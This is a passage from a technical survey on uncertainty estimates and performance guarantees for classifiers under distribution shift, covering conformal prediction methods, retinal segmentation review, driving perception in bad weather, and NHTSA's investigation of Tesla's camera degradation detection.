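The left side is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly $\alpha$. The procedure starts with a strict threshold, tests lower ones in a fixed order, and stops at the first failure. It keeps the last threshold that passed, or abstains on everything if none did.

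A valid test is of little use if systems rarely pass it, so Priye and colleagues calculate how much data makes a pass likely. Suppose the target is 90% precision, meaning that 90% of answers are right, with $\delta = 0.05$. A system with a true error rate of 5% then needs 179 accepted examples to have an 80% chance of a certificate, which it receives if at most 11 of them are errors.

Certifying fifty groups at once, such as fifty kinds of request, takes 450 accepted examples per group if the true error rate is 5%. This number reflects the groups having to share the 5% failure probability. If the true error rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407 accepted examples, because the gap to the 10% limit is one point instead of five, and the number of examples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

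### Certificates under shift

Priye and colleagues then tested what happens to a certificate when the data change. Their classifiers sorted requests to a virtual assistant by intent, and some requests were out of scope, meaning they fitted none of the assistant's categories. When these requests rose to 30% of the traffic, the precision of the old thresholds fell to 75.3%, below the certified 90%.

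Reweighting repaired this at a price. Coverage in the table is the share of requests the system answered.

| Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |

The system answered more requests with estimated weights but missed its target. Exact weights require the true frequency of out-of-scope requests before and after the change, which an operator would rarely know without labelling new traffic.

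In another test, the researchers turned a share of the confident correct predictions into errors without changing the inputs. Every input was as common as before, so all the weights equalled one and contained no information about the change. The two-feature example has a similar problem, although its inputs do change. Reweighting the clean examples to match the noisy inputs exactly would give an estimated accuracy of 97.2%, compared with a true accuracy of 72.6%, because the clean examples keep the old relation between input and label.

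Only recalibrating on new labels helped. When 5% of outcomes were altered, this restored precision to 91.3%, and the system answered 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no threshold passed, so the system abstained on every request.

Monitoring was too slow to compensate. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% shift of this kind within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A small rise in errors is hard to detect in so small a sample, and the system would have kept answering in the meantime.

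Some systems are designed for particular shifts. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) certifies a separate threshold for each known type of shift and applies a more cautious one to unfamiliar inputs. No guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so for these it reports only how often the error limit was exceeded in tests. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) covers any covariate shift in which no input becomes more than $B$ times as common. It needs unlabelled inputs from the new setting, and returns no threshold if it can't certify one.

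### An audit model trained on new labels

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about the type of shift, but requires a small labelled sample from the new population that is exchangeable with the inputs the classifier will receive.

Such a sample is already enough for ordinary split conformal prediction to reach its target on average. The remaining problem is how coverage is distributed. If a classifier has memorised 90% of the population and fails on the rest, it can reach 90% coverage while missing every difficult case. Audited conformal prediction tries to even this out:

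1. Split the new labelled examples into two parts.

2. On one part, record whether the old classifier was right each time. Train an audit model $\hat r(x)$ to predict this from the input and from signals such as confidence, entropy and distance from the training data.

3. With two classes, replace the old probabilities with $\hat r(x)$ for the predicted class and $1-\hat r(x)$ for the other.

4. Run split conformal prediction on the other part with these new probabilities.

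Suppose the old classifier gives a tissue sample a 98% probability of containing a tumour, but the audit model estimates that the classifier is right on only 60% of such samples. The probabilities become 60% for tumour and 40% for normal. If the conformal threshold includes every class above 30%, the output is "tumour or normal" and a pathologist has to decide. The average guarantee holds even if the audit model is poor, because step 4 uses fresh data.

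A second version uses the audit model to divide inputs into groups by reliability, and guarantees coverage within each group. The groups are only as good as the audit model. If $G$ is the set of inputs that truly belong to a group, $\hat G$ the audit model's version of it, and $e$ the probability that an input is in one but not the other, then

$$\text{coverage in } G \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\frac{(1+\alpha)\,e}{P(G)}$$

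The guarantee is weakest for rare groups. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $e = 0.02$, the bound is 79% for a group that makes up 20% of inputs and 46% for one that makes up 5%.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on tissue images, 90% from the hospital where the classifier had been trained and 10% from another, with 200 to 2,000 labelled examples. Every method reached 90% coverage on average, but plain conformal prediction, with or without temperature scaling, covered too few of the images on which the classifier was unreliable. Retraining the classifier gave needlessly large sets that were no better matched to the difficulty of the image. The audited versions covered more of the unreliable images, with sets about as small as those from plain conformal prediction. Results were similar on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images at very low contrast.

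Most of the images in these tests were familiar, so the tests were mild compared with moving a classifier to a new hospital. The method must also split an already small sample between training the audit model and calibration, and another shift would require new labels.

### A guarantee for each answer

All of these guarantees are about averages. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that either abstain or give an answer that is certain to be right. The certainty comes from an assumption called realizability, which means that some classifier $h^*$ in the set $\mathcal{H}$ chosen by the engineer labels every input correctly, both in training and after the shift.

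The learner keeps every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ that makes no mistakes on the training data, so $h^*$ must be among them. If they all agree on a new input, their answer matches that of $h^*$ and is therefore right. If any two disagree, the learner abstains, because either could be $h^*$. This argument does not depend on the distribution of the inputs, so the guarantee holds under any shift that leaves $h^*$ correct, even if the new inputs have no overlap with the training data.

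Suppose a learner assumes that a part is faulty if some measurement exceeds an unknown limit. In the training data, all parts measuring up to 3 were sound and all parts measuring 5 or more were faulty. Every limit between 3 and 5 fits, so the learner abstains at 4. It answers "faulty" at 100, although it has never seen such a value. If parts above 50 are sound, that answer is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the training data.

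A shift can't make the answers wrong under this assumption, but it can make them rare. Balcan and colleagues measure this with a disagreement coefficient for a shift from distribution $P$ to distribution $Q$:

$$\Theta_{P\to Q}(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r>\varepsilon}\frac{P_Q(\text{some classifiers with error at most } r \text{ under } P \text{ disagree})}{r}$$

With enough training data, the expected share of inputs answered is at least $1 - \Theta\varepsilon - \delta$. For example, suppose the measurements are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true limit is 0.5. Classifiers with error at most $r$ have limits within $r$ of 0.5 and disagree on a stretch of length $2r$, so $\Theta = 2$. If the new measurements are instead spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, they are five times as likely to fall in that stretch, so $\Theta = 10$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the guaranteed share of inputs answered falls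 from 98% to 90% (less $\delta$ in both cases).

This learner would handle underspecification well. On the collages of Teney and colleagues, it would abstain when the digit and the vehicle indicated different labels, as long as $\mathcal{H}$ contained an accurate rule for each.

Choosing $\mathcal{H}$ is difficult. If it is too small, it may not contain the true rule. Large neural networks can fit almost any labelling, so for nearly every new input, two networks that fit the training data would give opposite labels. A learner that considered all such networks would abstain almost everywhere. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to implement their method efficiently for neural networks. They relax the assumption to allow some training errors, but the learner must then consider every classifier within the allowed error rate, so all of them agree on fewer inputs.

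### What an engineer must know about the shift

A limit on the size of the shift can also support a guarantee. If a shift can raise each conformal score by at most 0.1, adding 0.1 to the threshold preserves coverage. In the road-camera example, the threshold would rise from 0.60 to 0.70, and the image whose prediction set was empty would get the set "car, truck". *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) instead uses the statistical distance between old and new data to bound the loss of coverage.

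*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested methods with such limits on ImageNet-C. These methods kept higher coverage than plain split conformal prediction, but a fixed limit became too small as the corruption grew more severe, and a larger limit made the prediction sets bigger.

| Method | What the engineer needs | What the guarantee covers | What can break it |
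|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Labelled examples exchangeable with new data | Average coverage of the sets | Any later shift |
| Reweighted conformal prediction | The ratio of new to old input frequencies | Average coverage of the sets | A changed relation between input and label, or inputs with no counterpart in the old data |
| Conformal prediction with a shift limit | The largest possible shift | Average coverage for any shift within the limit | A larger shift |
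| Certified threshold | Labelled examples from the same distribution as new data | Error rate among answers, with probability $1-\delta$ | Any later shift |
| Audited conformal prediction | A small labelled sample from the new population | Average coverage, or coverage within estimated groups | Another shift |
| Reliable learning | A set of classifiers that contains the true rule | Every answer | A true rule outside the set |

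Reweighting and shift limits need no new labels, so they are attractive when labels are slow or expensive to obtain. But unlabelled inputs alone are not enough to check whether the relation between input and label has stayed the same, or to measure how far the scores of the true classes have moved.

New labels avoid both problems. A conformal threshold with 90% coverage requires at least nine labelled examples, and certifying 90% precision with $\delta = 0.05$ requires at least 29 accepted examples, all classified correctly. Useful prediction sets and a realistic chance of certification usually require hundreds of labelled examples, and new ones are needed after each shift.

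## Uncertainty signals in medicine and driving

An uncertainty signal prevents errors only if it leads to a different action. In a clinic, a doctor can read the scans for which the classifier's uncertainty is high. In a car with driver assistance, the driver may have to take over within seconds.

### Sending uncertain scans to a clinician

A referral system is a selective classifier that sends the scans it doesn't answer to a clinician. If it answers a share $c$ of the scans with selective risk $r$, and clinicians are wrong on a share $h$ of the rest, the error rate of the whole system is

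$$e = c\,r + (1-c)\,h$$

The earlier system answered 800 of 1,000 scans with 16 errors. If the classifier had also answered the other 200 and got 40 wrong, the error rate would have been 5.6%. If the system instead refers that 20% of scans to clinicians, and they get 5% of them wrong, they add 10 errors and the overall error rate is 2.6%.

A new scanner can disrupt this in two ways. If accuracy falls but confidence doesn't, the system might still answer 800 scans but get 15% of them wrong. The overall error rate is then 13%, but clinicians still receive 200 scans, so their workload doesn't reveal the problem. If confidence falls too, the system might answer only 300 scans, still with a 2% error rate. The overall error rate is then 4.1%, but clinicians receive 700 scans instead of 200.

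The first outcome is a realistic danger, since calibration worsened on the corrupted skin images of Hekler and colleagues.

### Retinal vessels under noise and blur

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, measured how much error remains after review of parts of an image instead of whole scans. In segmentation, a network classifies every pixel, in this case to mark the blood vessels in photographs of the retina. A mistake can change a screening decision for diabetic eye disease or glaucoma. Maganti used 16 photographs from the DRIVE collection to train the network, four more to set the thresholds, and 20 to test the result.

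Maganti measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, using 30 passes, and with test-time augmentation. Test-time augmentation runs the network on the original image and five flipped or rotated copies, undoes the flips and rotations on the outputs, and measures how much the outputs disagree about each pixel. Maganti combined each method with three rules for choosing the pixels to review. The first used a fixed uncertainty threshold, and the second took the most uncertain 25% of each image. The third multiplied the uncertainty by $1 - 2|p-0.5|$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a vessel. At equal uncertainty, a pixel with $p = 52\%$ gets six times the score of one with $p = 92\%$.

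| Uncertainty from | Rule | Pixels sent to review | Error rate before | Error rate among accepted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Fixed threshold | 33.4% | 6.58% | 4.84% |
| Dropout | Fixed share per image | 25.0% | 6.58% | 3.79% |
| Dropout | Weighted by $p$ | 10.9% | 6.58% | 3.37% |
| Flips and rotations | Fixed threshold | 13.2% | 6.40% | 2.87% |
| Flips and rotations | Fixed share per image | 25.0% | 6.40% | 1.31% |
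| Flips and rotations | Weighted by $p$ | 12.1% | 6.40% | 2.88% |

All three dropout rows use the same uncertainty values, which had an AUROC of 0.722 for telling wrong pixels from right ones. The error rate among accepted pixels fell by between 26% and 49% depending on the rule, so AUROC alone doesn't determine how much error a review will remove.

The comparison omits the simplest baseline, the network's plain confidence. Maganti gives a single pass through the network an AUROC of 0.5 on the grounds that it provides no uncertainty estimate, but the probability $p$ already provides one. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, plain confidence did about as well as most of the elaborate methods. Weighting the dropout scores by $p$ improved the results, which suggests that plain confidence would have been competitive here too.

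Maganti also tried the network on two other collections without retraining it. They differ from DRIVE in equipment, resolution and annotation, and one consists of photographs of children. The measure of segmentation quality was the Dice score, which compares the predicted vessels with the true ones:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of vessel pixels the network labelled correctly, $FP$ the number of background pixels it labelled as vessels, and $FN$ the number of vessel pixels it missed. A perfect outline scores 1. The Dice score fell from 0.791 on DRIVE to about 0.727 on both collections, while the AUROC of uncertainty fell only slightly, from 0.850 to 0.846 on one and 0.835 on the other.

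Maganti concludes that review stays reliable where it matters most. The stable AUROC is encouraging, but Maganti does not report error rates after review for the two new collections. Even within DRIVE, the same 30-pass dropout method has an AUROC of 0.722 in one experiment and 0.838 in another, so a difference of 0.01 between collections means little.

The study measures the effect of review on deliberately corrupted images. The mild corruption added faint noise and a slight blur, and the strong one added heavier noise and blur and reduced the resolution by a factor of four. The last row is a calculation that assumes review of 25% of the pixels, as in the main experiment.

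| | Clean | Mild corruption | Strong corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.764 | 0.517 | 0.186 |
| AUROC of uncertainty for errors | 0.765 | 0.648 | 0.655 |
| Fall in error rate among accepted pixels | 45.6% | 7.9% | 25.0% |
| Share of all errors sent to review | 59% | 31% | 44% |

Maganti points out that strong corruption cut the Dice score by 75% but the AUROC by only 14%. The two percentages aren't comparable, because a useless ranking has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. The AUROC's margin above 0.5 fell from 0.265 to 0.155, a loss of 42%.

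With a ranking this weak, reviewers would check many correct pixels and miss many errors. Under strong corruption, the most uncertain quarter of the pixels contained 44% of the errors, compared with about 25% expected in a random quarter, so more than half of the errors would go unchecked. Under mild corruption, the review caught an even smaller share of the errors, although the AUROC was almost the same, because a review depends only on the top of the ranking.

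The weak ranking is a more likely reason for the poor recovery than the one Maganti gives, which is that most pixels were wrong under strong corruption. A Dice score of 0.186 doesn't imply that most pixels were wrong. Vessels cover only 10 to 15% of a retinal photograph, so a network that missed 90% of them and made no other mistakes would score about 0.18 while classifying about 89% of pixels correctly. The measured improvement is also evidence against Maganti's explanation. If 60% of pixels had been wrong, reviewing a quarter of the image could have lowered the error rate among the rest by at most 22%, even with a perfect ranking, but the measured fall was 25%.

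Some errors escaped review even on clean images. Neither source of uncertainty reliably caught bright reflections that the network confidently took for vessels.

### Recognising and locating objects in bad weather

Driving systems must identify objects and locate them, and either prediction can fail without the other. Diet and colleagues measured both on the same traffic images. They cut out one object at a time and trained one network to name it and another to draw a box around it. The table gives results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of their three architectures. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. The box calibration results are for a version with Monte Carlo dropout, because the plain network gives no uncertainty for a box.

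| Test images | Accuracy of class | ECE of class | Overlap of boxes | ECE of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.8% | 0.011 | 0.858 | 0.171 |
| Another camera, in Germany | 96.5% | 0.020 | 0.832 | 0.182 |
| Real snow and rain | 92.8% | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.187 |
| Unusual vehicles and postures | 89.5% | 0.057 | 0.817 | 0.206 |
| Simulated light fog | 91.2% | 0.017 | 0.836 | 0.197 |
| Simulated heavy fog | 83.0% | 0.033 | 0.784 | 0.242 |
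| Simulated light rain | 85.0% | 0.019 | 0.823 | 0.228 |
| Simulated heavy rain | 72.9% | 0.032 | 0.769 | 0.296 |

(The German, snow and unusual-object sets contain only pedestrians and vehicles. On clean images of pedestrians and vehicles, accuracy was 95.1%.)

The class confidence stayed well calibrated. In heavy rain, accuracy fell by 22 points but the ECE rose only to 0.032, so average confidence must have fallen to within about 3 points of accuracy, possibly because the training images included about 1,900 taken in real rain. The satellite classifiers, by contrast, stayed confident under cloud. Calibration was worst for unusual objects such as concrete mixers and seated people, although they reduced accuracy far less than heavy rain did.

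Good calibration is not enough to make driving in heavy rain safe. With an average confidence of about 73%, at least about a fifth of the objects must have a confidence below 90%. A car can't ignore a fifth of the objects on the road, so it needs another safe response to the low-confidence ones.

For two boxes of the same size, an overlap of 0.858 corresponds to a sideways error of about 8% of the box's width, and the 0.769 in heavy rain to about 13%. The box uncertainty was poor even on clean images. An ensemble of five networks drew slightly better boxes on those images, but its box ECE was 0.299, compared with 0.171 with dropout. Low class uncertainty can't be used instead to judge whether a box is accurate, because in real snow and rain the class predictions were as well calibrated as on clean images, while the boxes were clearly worse.

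The best place to apply dropout also depended on the shift. For class predictions, Diet and colleagues found that dropout directly after the feature-extracting layers worked well in rain, while dropout just before the output worked better for unusual objects.

Every image in this study contained an object, and the cut-out was always large enough to show all of it. A real system must first find the object. If it fails to detect a car ahead, it produces no class probability or box for that car, so it has no low confidence score to act on.

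### The investigation of Tesla's system in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating a suspected failure of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system to react appropriately to poor visibility (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). When NHTSA closed this first stage in March 2026, it had narrowed the problem to the detection system's failure to recognise a degraded view and warn the driver.

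NHTSA reported that in the crashes it had reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. These conditions include glare and airborne obscurants. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

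These findings describe what the system did before the crashes, but they do not establish that a missed or late alert caused any of them. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because NHTSA selected crashes and has published no count of the drives on which the system recognised fog or glare in time. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

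Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions. In March 2026 it opened an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, which will also examine six more recent incidents. Such an analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

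In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a deadline of 12 August. It asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, what confidence value triggers an alert, and how much time passes between the first obstruction of the view, its detection and the alert. It also asked for the detector's counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms, and the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust. One would ask these questions about any trained classifier, and a detector trained mostly on fog might specialise in fog.

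Suppose one minute of driving in 1,000 has dangerously poor visibility, and a detector recognises 95% of such minutes but gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. A manufacturer could raise the threshold to annoy drivers less, but the detector would then miss more real cases. NHTSA asked Tesla about this trade-off in Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

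### What a safe response to uncertainty needs

The clinician or driver who takes over must be able to do the task and must know that it is now theirs. Based on the reported circumstances of the nine crashes, NHTSA thinks the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. In an earlier investigation of Autopilot, another Tesla system, NHTSA found that controls and warnings were insufficient in some circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision. This is evidence from real use that naming a human as the fallback isn't enough, although it doesn't show which warning would work. If a driver needs three seconds to understand an alert and brake, an alert two seconds before a collision comes too late, however accurate it is.

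The retinal study did not test this requirement. No clinicians took part, so nobody knows how many of the referred pixels they would have corrected.

Reviewing a fixed share of each image keeps the workload constant, but under strong corruption it left more than half of the errors unchecked. A fixed threshold can send more cases to review as uncertainty rises, but someone has to be available to review them. Even a fixed share can be hard to manage, since a quarter of a 512-by-512 image is 65,536 pixels, and Maganti acknowledges that scattered pixels may be impractical to review. The experiments measured how many errors remained at a given workload, but did not test whether a clinic could handle that workload.

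**Fresh labelled samples** must include cases that the classifier was confident about. A clinic that checks only the referred scans learns nothing about errors among the scans the classifier answered. Suppose clinicians also check a random 2% of the 800 scans it answers each day. Over five days, they would expect 1.6 errors among 80 scans at a selective risk of 2%, and 12 at a risk of 15%. A rise to 15% would soon be obvious, but a rise to 4% would add only 1.6 expected errors and could go unnoticed for weeks.

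Experiments support part of this requirement. Priye and colleagues met their precision target again by recalibrating on new labels when the change was small, though their monitor was slow to detect such changes. Maganti recommends tracking the AUROC on a small labelled sample and flagging whole images when it falls below about 0.70. That rule is untested, and it could trigger false alarms because dropout scored only 0.722 on clean images.

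Tesla's detection system is meant to judge the view rather than the objects in it, which would provide a check that doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence. But it monitors the same cameras that FSD uses to drive, so the two may fail in the same scenes. Suppose a classifier is confidently wrong in 5% of foggy scenes and a separate monitor misses the fog in 10% of them. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.5% of foggy scenes. If the monitor misses the fog in every scene the classifier gets wrong, both fail in 5% and the monitor catches none of the classifier's errors.

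A different sensor might fail under different conditions. NHTSA asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The request doesn't establish that radar would have changed the outcome of any crash. None of the experiments described here compares a monitor that shares the classifier's sensor with one that has its own, so the case for a separate sensor rests on the arithmetic of how often the monitor and classifier would fail together.
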